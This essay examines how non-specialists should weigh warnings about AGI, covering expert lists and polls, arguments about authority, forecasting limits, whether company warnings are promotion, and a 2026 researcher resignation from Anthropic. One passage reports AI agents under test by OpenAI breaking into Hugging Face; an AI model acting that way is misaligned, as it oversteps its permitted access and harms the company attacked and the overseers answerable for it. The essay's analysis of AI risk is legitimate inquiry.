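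Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex thought that critics kept changing their demands. When he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than internet cranks believed in it. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk did, critics complained that no real experts agreed with them. He answered with a list of ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and Irving Good. Each researcher had to be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist in industry. Each also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", the point at which machines start designing better machines. Besides Russell, the list included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning.

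The list refutes the claim that genuine AI researchers weren't worried. It can't show how common the worry was, because Alexander chose people for having strong opinions. Some of them weren't worried. Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

The list also gave little support to anyone who thought AGI was imminent. Legg gave the earliest date for human-level AI, the mid-2020s, which was about ten years away. Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, thought superhuman AI might come in the next 20 to 30 years. David McAllester wouldn't give a date, and quoted John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, as saying that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years. Alexander agreed with the sceptics that nobody was anywhere near AGI. So someone in 2015 who listened only to the most alarmed specialists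 would still not have concluded that AGI was five years away.

A writer at Econlib drew a different lesson from the rival lists. He noted that there are long lists of experts on each side of the minimum wage debate, and took this to mean that economists don't know enough to say who is right. He wrote that if the same was true of threats from AI, he was very worried.

In 2016 Etzioni tried to replace the lists with a poll, which he reported in MIT Technology Review under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. The poll went to 193 leading researchers who had been honoured as fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 replied. Respondents were given Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when people would achieve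 it.

| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
| --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5% of the respondents superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and then reported the answers as if he had asked whether it was dangerous. Someone can expect it to take more than 25 years, as Russell himself had answered in the poll, and still be very worried about it.

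Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, which relied on the same assumption Ng had made, that a distant danger is no cause for alarm. But Etzioni's question was reasonable for someone who wants to know about timing, and none of the 80 respondents expected superintelligence within ten years. Those ten years ended in September 2026 without a machine that clearly met Bostrom's definition. This is only a mild success for the specialists, since most laypeople would probably have said the same. The poll also grouped respondents who expected superintelligence in 2045 with those who expected it in 2500, so we can't learn much from it about how far away they thought it was.

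Until 2023, people mostly used the specialists-only view to dismiss warnings. That year, Hinton's change of mind was front-page news. He and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2015, Bengio had been one of the reassuring specialists. He told Popular Science that there were "crazy people out there who believe these claims of extreme danger to humanity", and feared that they might attack researchers like him.

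These two clearly worked in AI, so a listener who had ignored Hawking because he was a physicist now had to take the danger more seriously or find a new reason not to. But listening only to specialists didn't settle the matter, because Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, continued to reject such fears. A layperson still faced Goldman's problem of choosing between experts. Bengio's reversal also weakens the reassurance of 2015. If a leading specialist could be that confident and later change his mind, his colleagues' confidence deserved less weight than Popular Science gave it.

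### Which specialists?

A more basic difficulty is deciding who counts as an expert. In *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, found that whether experts disagreed with him depended on whom he called an expert. His first example was his atheism. Most academics who specialise in arguments about God are religious, so he was in the minority among them. But about 73% of philosophers in one survey were atheists, as were most physicists in others, so he was in the majority if the experts are people who study the fundamental nature of the universe.

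He added that most scholars who study God believed before they knew the arguments, because an atheist is unlikely to spend a career on those arguments. He expected the same with AGI. Someone who thinks it is centuries away probably won't choose to work on it, so a poll of AGI researchers will tend to give dates that are too early. A similar effect could make AI researchers in general seem too relaxed about danger, since people who think a technology might kill everyone are presumably less keen to build it. Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are harder to explain this way, because both men joined the field long before they came to fear it.

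Muehlhauser worried that AGI would turn out extremely badly in the long run. A survey of the 100 most-cited AI authors suggested that they were less pessimistic, but he doubted that they were the right people to ask. In his experience, AI researchers knew a lot about current methods but had seldom thought or read much about long-term effects. One could instead ask "AGI impact experts", though no credential exists for that, and the most likely candidates had no special record of predicting anything. They knew the arguments and who had made them. Goldman would call them experts only in a weak sense, because people can know everything that has been said about a question and still get the answer wrong.

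Muehlhauser's readers argued about the selection effect. One wrote that if people who study the impact of AGI were already afraid of it, nobody should rule out the many AI researchers who don't study it. Another thought the comparison with religion was bad, since parents raise children to believe in God but don't teach them about hostile AI. Someone else replied that children learn about hostile AI from films such as *The Matrix* instead.

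Another reader thought that Muehlhauser was looking at the wrong group. This reader argued that a belief that AGI will be catastrophic is also a belief about humanity's long-term future, and that it conflicts with many other beliefs intelligent people hold about that future. To find out whether the Bible is right about God, you should ask experts on religion, not only experts on the Bible. By the same reasoning, warnings about AGI are a matter for experts on the long-term future, who might be historians, economists, philosophers, politicians or, perhaps best of all, superforecasters (people with accurate records in forecasting tournaments). The suggestion is sensible, but it shows that "only specialists count" doesn't decide much by itself, because this reader's definition makes Brooks an outsider too.

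Even within one field, different groups of members may give different answers. In a footnote, Muehlhauser compared two polls of attendees at conferences on the foundations of quantum physics, both on when there would be a working and useful quantum computer.

| Answer | 2011 conference | Conference two years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 10 years | 9% | 9% |
| 10 to 25 years | 42% | 22% |
| 25 to 50 years | 30% | 20% |
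| 50 to 100 years | 0% | 21% |
| Never | 15% | 12% |

At the first conference, 51% expected one within 25 years, but at the second, two years later, only 31% did. It is more likely that the answer depended on who attended than that these physicists had become much more pessimistic.

Muehlhauser also considered Nick Beckstead's suggestion to believe what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence. Beckstead's signs of trustworthiness include business success and respected scientific achievements, so Gates, Musk and Hawking would count again. But sensible people often defer to specialists on technical matters, so they too would have to decide which specialists to ask. Muehlhauser wrote that in practice, when he can't find an obvious and fairly trustworthy group of experts, he stops looking for a consensus and remains very uncertain whether his view is contrarian.

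### Outsiders who pass on what specialists know

Another weakness of the strict view is that an outsider's warning may not be based on his own judgement. A politician who warns of a hurricane is usually repeating what meteorologists have told her, and nobody accuses her of trespassing. Einstein likewise passed on what physicists closer to the work had told him when he wrote to President Roosevelt about uranium in 1939. Hawking published his best-known warning with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Ballantyne allows for this. He thinks that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and that doing so can be acceptable if a colleague from the other field checks their answer and finds that it sounds right.

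Outsiders can also say things that specialists keep to themselves. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell as saying that senior AI researchers who had never expressed concern in public were privately coming to think that the issue needed very serious attention. A famous friend who repeats what a specialist said in private gives the public new evidence, but adds little besides publicity if the specialist has already spoken publicly.

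An outsider who passes on specialists' views has to choose the specialists, and that takes some skill. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers, people who make judgements outside their own field, have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But in their view, trespassers are justified only if they also know how to defer and to whom.

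Invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Suppose a specialist has an 80% chance of being alarmed if AGI is near and a 23% chance if it is far, a ratio of about 3.5. An outsider who picks one specialist at random and accurately reports that person's view passes on the full ratio. Now suppose he talks to ten specialists who form their opinions independently, and gives a warning if any of them is alarmed. If AGI is near, he is almost certain to find an alarmed one. If it is far, the chance that all ten are calm is 0.77 to the tenth power, or about 7%, so he still finds an alarmed one 93% of the time. The ratio for his warning is therefore about 1.08. He may be accurately reporting a real specialist's view, but his warning is almost worthless as evidence that AGI is near.

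Musk may have been an outsider of this kind in 2014. Legg's public prediction of the mid-2020s was close to Musk's outer limit, so Musk could have been repeating one optimistic insider's date and making it a little earlier. Readers couldn't tell, because he hadn't said whose views, if anyone's, he was passing on. Readers of Hawking's article could ask Russell how far it reflected an AI researcher's opinion.

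## The view that nobody is yet an expert on AGI and only arguments count

On this view, there is little point in choosing between specialists, because none of them know the answer. Surgeons can learn from past operations and engineers from bridges that stayed up, but nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows from experience how long it will take or what will happen afterwards. If experience with today's AI doesn't carry over to AGI, an AI researcher's credentials matter little more than a physicist's, and listeners should judge the arguments rather than who is making them.

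In a dispute on LessWrong, one participant wrote that the smarter people worth listening to were those with relevant industry experience or academic qualifications. A critic replied that AGI doesn't exist, so it was "far from clear that anyone on earth has 'relevant' industry experience". The critic added that people can do a six-year doctorate in AI without hearing a word about the risks of AGI. Credentials couldn't settle the matter, because LeCun and Russell both have impeccable credentials, and if either is right about those risks, the other is badly wrong.

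The first participant answered that if nobody has relevant experience because AGI would be a huge leap from today's AI, then the amateurs who warn about it have none either, and such a leap presumably won't happen soon. The point about amateurs is right, but the one about timing is less certain, because researchers may not know what is missing, and it could turn out to be small.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, call a lack of expert consensus "a sign of an immature technical field" in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe, whereas the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are split two to one on superintelligence. They admit that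 immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near a bomb. But nobody can make a nuclear bomb without understanding it, they argue, while AI companies grow their systems without knowing how they work inside, so researchers could build something dangerous while still disagreeing about it. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to assess the arguments for themselves.

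The comparison with thermonuclear war is a little unfair, because the danger of such a war follows from what the bombs are known to do, and nobody has an AGI to examine. A fairer comparison would be with physicists a few years before the Manhattan Project, who didn't agree that a chain reaction was possible. If companies can build AGI without understanding it, experts will probably disagree regardless of whether it is four or forty years away, so their disagreement is no reason to think that AGI is either near or far off.

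### How an argument can make its author irrelevant

A speaker's reliability is evidence when there is no other evidence to consider. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains why it should stop mattering once there is an argument to read. If a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist keeps at most a minor advantage.

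Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement 90% likely to be slippery when it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should think the pavement 9% likely to be slippery (10% × 90%). Someone who sees the sprinkler running should think it 90% likely, and learning that it is also night doesn't change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky says that the sprinkler "screens off" the night, meaning that the pavement and the night are conditionally independent given the sprinkler.

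Expert opinion works in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come across those arguments and believe the claim. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. A listener who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on a warning. Suppose that if AGI is near, there is a 50% chance that a strong argument for its being near exists, and if AGI is far off, the chance is 10%. Experts who know of such an argument warn 80% of the time, and those who know of none warn 10% of the time. The listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near.

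| What the listener knows | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An expert has warned | 2.6 | 23% |
| There is a strong argument | 5 | 36% |
| There is a strong argument, and an expert has warned | 5 | 36% |
| There is no strong argument, but an expert has warned | 0.56 | 6% |

People find the last row hardest to accept. A listener who has examined everything the expert relied on and found nothing strong should be less worried than before the warning, however eminent the expert is.

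### Where the speaker still matters

Relying on arguments alone works only if the listener has the whole argument and can judge it. Yudkowsky writes that technical steps are "just impressive noises" to anyone who can't follow them, and that it then matters a great deal who is making the argument.

A reader who commented on the essay in 2024 thought that people often can't follow the steps of an argument and don't realise it. Popular cranks tend to be better debaters than experts, and their audiences think they understand the technical arguments when they don't. One flaw can ruin an argument, and somebody who has checked only half of it may have missed the flaw. Yudkowsky himself made an exception for global warming. He wrote that so many observations bear on it that people who check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to pick the right authority.

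Listeners also rarely have the whole argument. A commenter named Robin told Yudkowsky that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. If a researcher at an AI company gives a warning after seeing unpublished results, even someone who has read every published paper can learn from it. This was the best reason to take notice of what Musk said about DeepMind in 2014.

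Yudkowsky makes the smaller concessions that good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that some steps in an argument can only be judged with intuitions that take decades to acquire. He would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, an authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But he says "algebra trumps authority" in the case of an error he found in one of Jaynes's books.

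Judging by arguments alone works best for the claim that AGI is possible. Most readers can follow the argument that no physical law prevents a machine from outthinking a brain, and once they have, Hawking's endorsement adds almost nothing. An argument about when AGI will arrive is much harder to assess in full because it depends on many research results, on judgement about which of them matter, and sometimes on unpublished work. In this respect it is more like an argument about global warming than a proof in algebra, which readers can check for themselves. This is a problem for the view, because the lack of experts is also most obvious on the question of dates.

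### What experts' calm shows

If nobody can tell when AGI will arrive, experts' calm should count for no more than their alarm. Yudkowsky argued for something close to this in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which begins with a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If the students had acted independently, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only 10% of students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it.

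Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so they all try to look calm while watching others do the same. In an earlier essay, *Bystander Apathy*, he also mentioned that everyone hopes somebody else will take responsibility. He thinks a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He predicted that there would be no such signal for AGI, that people would be able to explain away every sign, and that many researchers would still call AGI distant when it was almost finished.

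Embarrassment was only part of his reasoning. He also thought that researchers judged the distance to AGI by things that wouldn't change until too late:

- They didn't know how to build it. But the date depends on what the best-informed group knows, and most researchers aren't in that group.
- Their work felt difficult. But people at the frontier always work on whatever is difficult at the time. The most common answer when he asked on Twitter was that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.
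- Their systems still seemed stupid. But he thought that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be AGI.

Yudkowsky expected these signs only at the end, but at least the last of them came earlier. A LessWrong reader later wrote that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether that made it AGI, which by most definitions it didn't.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people who confidently predicted long timelines were relying on an actual model of progress. At a conference, he heard a panel of famous researchers mostly agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that no system would score 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine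 can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later there was a breakthrough on the schemas, though it fell short of 80%. The story shows that the panel hadn't thought much about the near future, but not that they were wrong about it, since the prediction had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote.

The more likely researchers would be to stay calm if AGI were near, the weaker their calm is as evidence that it is far. Suppose they would be calm 95% of the time if AGI were far and 80% of the time if it were near. Their calm then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.84 and lowers a 10% estimate that AGI is near only to about 9%. If they would be calm only 20% of the time when AGI was near, the ratio would be about 0.21 and the estimate would fall to about 2%. Yudkowsky is in effect arguing that researchers would be calm at least 80% of the time if AGI were near.

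His argument also implies that alarm from researchers who are usually calm is evidence that AGI is near. If they are calm 80% of the time when AGI is near and 95% of the time when it is far, they are alarmed 20% and 5% of the time. Their alarm is therefore four times as likely when AGI is near, and would raise the 10% to about 31%. Yudkowsky didn't extend this to the general public, because he expected any widespread panic to be a coincidence, set off by something like a Hollywood film.

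Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She tentatively accepts that people are ashamed to look afraid, but doubts that they are waiting for an alarm. Real fire alarms often don't get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. Usually, she thinks, one person asks whether anybody can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Society responds to many risks in this way. Concern about the ozone layer, for example, grew without any single event that convinced everyone.

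Grace also questions whether the groups in the experiment were biased at all. Three people have more information between them than one, and the ones who stayed were right, since there was no fire. But they were right only because psychologists wouldn't expose students to a real fire, so the result is weak evidence of how well groups judge real danger. The explanations they gave afterwards also offer little reason to trust their judgment. Several had taken the smoke for smog, and two thought it was a truth gas to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

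Alarm among AI scientists later grew a great deal without a decisive signal, which fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, more than 300 of these scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Yudkowsky was right that there would be no agreement, as LeCun and Ng still dismiss the danger. But if researchers do become alarmed as evidence builds up, their calm in 2015 was at least slight evidence that AGI wasn't imminent, and it didn't arrive in the next five years.

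Grace thinks that a famous person's warning, such as "Stephen Hawking now says AI is a problem", is more like a fire alarm than a technical advance such as the AlphaGo program beating the best human Go players. With the warning, somebody else has taken responsibility for judging the danger. That is a reason to expect famous warnings to prompt people to act, whether or not AGI is near.

### The case for deference

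Most people can't judge the arguments about AGI, so telling them to do so is poor advice. The LessWrong participant who had defended credentials pointed out that people take their illnesses to a doctor, not to an unqualified smart person. Working out from first principles who reasons well is much harder than checking qualifications. The critic agreed that deferring to qualified people is a good rule of thumb for anyone who lacks the time, skills or motivation to work out what is true.

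Even people who can follow the arguments have reason to be modest. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student who researches the subject writes that many people who are at least as smart, know more and have thought about it for longer disagree with the student, and that the student's own opinion keeps switching depending on what the student is reading.

Disagreement among careful people is a serious problem for this view. Suppose that people who have studied the arguments equally carefully are evenly split on whether AGI is near. Whichever side is right, half of them are wrong, so careful study has done no better than tossing a coin. If one more person studies the arguments just as carefully, their verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means it is almost no evidence either way. To do better, that person needs a specific reason to think the other side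 has made a mistake.

Deferring to experts doesn't yield a date either, because it is hard to decide who the experts are, as Muehlhauser points out, and the student's estimates are extremely wide. The student gives a 5 to 95% chance that AI will match people at tasks such as science and strategic planning within 10 to 40 years and, if it does, a 0.1 to 95% chance of a catastrophically bad outcome.

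The student would be moved most by somebody with clear expertise who had carefully considered the other side's case, especially if that person disagreed with close colleagues. Another MIRI researcher who agreed with Yudkowsky would count for little. Concessions are also useful, and the student thinks that many sceptics, read closely, concede much of what the worried side claims. This is a sound way for someone who can't settle the argument to use testimony, because people rarely concede a point that hurts their case unless they think it is true.

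### Probabilities that nobody can justify

Some sceptics agree that nobody is yet an expert on AGI but don't think arguments can make up for the lack of expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), both computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity is reliable enough to guide government policy.

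Proponents of this view point out that car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and that scientists can combine data on thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a huge one will hit. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters must rely on their own judgement, and their judgements vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction by AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

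Track records can't settle who is right about such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, ten thousand times too high, and their average score would hardly change. If the floor is ε, the expected difference between the two forecasters' average scores is roughly ε² under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule. Chance variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million for a floor of 1%.

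Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess isn't one, but they don't object to academics or companies using such forecasts. They accept that people can show skill at predicting AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests. The arrival of AGI resembles these milestones more than extinction does, so their argument is stronger against probabilities of catastrophe than against dates for AGI. They worry that forecasts of dates use definitions that are too weak. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed only because the question defined parity by performance in exams.

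A product manager at Metaculus replied that Narayanan and Kapoor were making forecasts too, only without numbers. They had written that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction, but not by how much. The reply also said that Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

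The Ukraine example doesn't help much because those forecasters could follow reports of troops at the border and soon learned whether they were right. The point about hidden forecasts is stronger, and a reader of the original essay made a similar one. If the risk is too uncertain to estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it.

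## The view that warnings from AI companies are promotion

Many of the people who warn about AGI work for companies that are trying to build it, and some critics think the warnings help those companies sell it. A product that could end the world would have to be extremely powerful, and investors want to fund powerful technology. Someone who hears that next year's model might escape human control may well conclude that it could also do most of the world's office work.

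Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made this argument to Barfield (2025) in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*. He said companies have made big investments that have to pay off, so they present the technology as "so dangerous that only I can operate it", and everyone else ends up depending on them.

Critics of the industry can help it in the same way. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's claims about what its technology can do but adds that the results will be terrible. Vice's *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all* put his point more bluntly, saying that people tell you "this could ruin us all" when they're selling something. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has since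 complained that critical researchers chase the latest hyped technology, which few people use yet, instead of technologies that already do harm.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". For example, the claim that AGI will solve climate change can be used to dismiss concerns about how much electricity data centres use. The promise of AGI also sustains investment in computing. The institute argues that warnings of extinction often have the same effect, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race with China. OpenAI's founding announcement in 2015 combined the promise and the warning in one sentence, which said that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage it.

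An embarrassing accident can also promote a company if people take it as evidence that its technology is powerful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people treated the break-in as a sign of emerging superintelligence, which reflects better on OpenAI than a security failure does. Two professors at the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, objected to that interpretation and saw "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI.

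Such promotion works better if reporters treat building AI as the qualification for predicting its future. The linguist Emily Bender complained in *Prospect*, a British magazine, in October 2026 about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, journalists believe people from the industry, whether thrilled or terrified, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". *Prospect*'s example was Hinton's appearance on the BBC programme *Newsnight*. He said it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at more than 10%, and the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god."

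The promotion argument fits some of what Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reports that a co-founder said in the company's video presentation that its training methods kept getting more efficient. He expected this to speed up as Anthropic approached recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, with Claude finding improvements by itself. Many of the warnings are about this prospect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said a chart from the presentation was an important factor in his decision. The chart's vertical axis has no numbers, a footnote labels it as only illustrative, and one website could not confirm where it came from. If the chart is genuine, it helped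 persuade investors to buy shares and also helped frighten an employee into leaving.

But the argument combines two claims, one about effects and one about motives. The AI Now Institute mostly claims that warnings help the industry whatever the people giving them intend, which could be true even if every warning were sincere and correct. Only the claim about motives, that people give warnings because they profit from them, gives listeners a reason not to believe them. A profit motive doesn't make a warning false, but it can make it useless as evidence, because a company that has built something dangerous and one that only wants to look as if it has would both profit from saying so. If both would give the same warning, its likelihood ratio is 1.

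### Why the cost of a warning matters

A costly signal is a statement or act that would be expensive for someone who did not believe it. Suppose a company gains G from a warning, in attention and investment, and the warning costs it C. If its managers believe in the danger, they also put some value, V, on reducing it. Then:

managers who don't believe the warning give it if G > C

managers who believe it give it if G + V > C

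Listeners learn very little from a warning given in an interview, because an interview costs almost nothing and a cynical manager would give the warning for the publicity alone. An action that costs more than the publicity is worth is better evidence, because only managers who believe the warning would take it. Suppose a company would lose $50 million by delaying a product and gain $10 million in good publicity. A cynic wouldn't delay, but a manager who would pay $100 million to reduce the danger would. If the publicity were worth $60 million, the cynic would delay too, so an observer has to subtract the benefits from the cost before drawing any conclusion. Even managers who believe the warning won't act if the cost is higher than the combined value to them of the publicity and the reduced danger, so a company's failure to make some enormous sacrifice doesn't prove that its managers are lying.

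The warnings in Anthropic's share prospectus were among the easiest to make in 2026. The prospectus refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The risks fill 93 of its 335 pages, against 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Nobody treats the length of Quantinuum's section as evidence that quantum computers are an imminent threat to humanity. Companies have to tell investors about serious risks, and leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit, while adding an unlikely one takes only a paragraph.

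The prospectus is more useful as evidence of whether alarm is good for business. In it, Anthropic tells investors that a serious accident at any AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring stricter regulation. So Anthropic's lawyers, at least, think public fear could hurt sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* noted that the prospectus also suggests Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with the risks, which is close to what Kersting had accused the industry of saying. Fear of other companies' AI therefore helps Anthropic, even though fear of AI in general hurts it.

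### Which way each interest pushes

People who describe warnings as promotion usually consider only what the speaker could gain by alarming people, though most speakers could also gain something by reassuring them.

| Speaker | What alarm could bring | What calm could bring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A laboratory seeking funds | Investors who think its product is powerful, and rules that smaller rivals can't afford | Fewer investigations, lawsuits and limits on what it can release |
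| A chip seller | More orders, if laboratories start to race | More orders, if governments don't limit training or exports |
| A departing employee | Attention, and perhaps a job at a safety organisation | Good relations with old employers and a chance of going back |
| A critic with a book | Readers, if the book predicts disaster | Readers, if the book says the fears are a distraction |

Anthropic needed money badly. Hindustan Times reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. The company therefore had a strong interest in looking powerful, but also in not scaring governments into stopping it. Together, these interests probably favour a moderate warning that presents the technology as dangerous enough to be impressive and the company as careful enough to be trusted with it. An employee who says that the company has no plan for controlling its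 product serves neither interest.

A book mainly gives its author a reason not to change sides. Yudkowsky held his views for many years before he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so royalties can't explain how he came to them. But the royalties would make it awkward for him to say that most people will be fine. Authors who have built a reputation on debunking such fears would also find it awkward to change sides.

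Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, had one of the clearest commercial interests in reassuring people about AI. In August he called talk of a singularity "made up". When Coxon resigned, Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but doubted his claims about the future, and he condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* reports that he also opposed more regulation of AI and American limits on selling chips to China. If governments took the warnings seriously, they might restrict the training of large models, which takes enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips. Huang would have had good commercial reasons to be reassuring whether AGI was two years away or fifty, so his reassurance has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like a warning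 that a laboratory loses little by giving.

Huang's behaviour also counts against the promotion argument. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so if talk of extinction reliably increased investment in AI, few people would have gained more from it than Huang, yet he tried to discourage it. Perhaps he misjudged his interests, or perhaps alarm helps the largest laboratories at the expense of their suppliers, but he evidently didn't think that fear was good advertising.

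### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and added that this was not a marketing stunt. More than 170 million people saw the post, by X's count.

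He left after four months, and Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. When Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He would probably have received much less because he was so new. But the timing of his departure is better evidence of sincerity than the amount he gave up, because someone who was only pretending to be afraid could have waited two more months and left with shares.

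However, Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University in November, a professor asked whether this weakened his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes his reply: "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." After some ridicule, he promised to give everything the shares earn to AI safety organisations, though he hadn't said which ones when The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) appeared the day after the share sale. The embarrassing exchange is weak evidence of whether he believes his warning. Coxon wants political action to slow OpenAI down, which would presumably reduce the value of his shares. The shares would give him a motive to exaggerate only if warnings help OpenAI, which is the claim in dispute.

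He may also have had more professional help than he admitted. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR Firm* summarises an investigation by the website Pirate Wires, which found that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had tried to arrange an interview for him the day after he resigned. When a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered "Not at all". If the report is right, that answer was at best misleading, which is a reason to trust him a little less. But using a publicist doesn't show that his warning was insincere, because people who believe that everyone may die would hire one too.

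The attention he received is not evidence either way. One of his former teammates from the International Mathematical Olympiad left Anthropic's safety team in late August and later gave a similar warning, but did not become famous. Lambert (2026) explained the difference in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* by saying that "fear sells" and that events such as the Hugging Face attack had made the public ready to listen. Fear certainly attracts readers to news stories, but that doesn't mean it helps companies sell AI.

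Coxon's most useful evidence is his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, and express their fears in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced the whole thread in which he wrote this. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect these people to sound alarmed in public and joke about the dangers in private.

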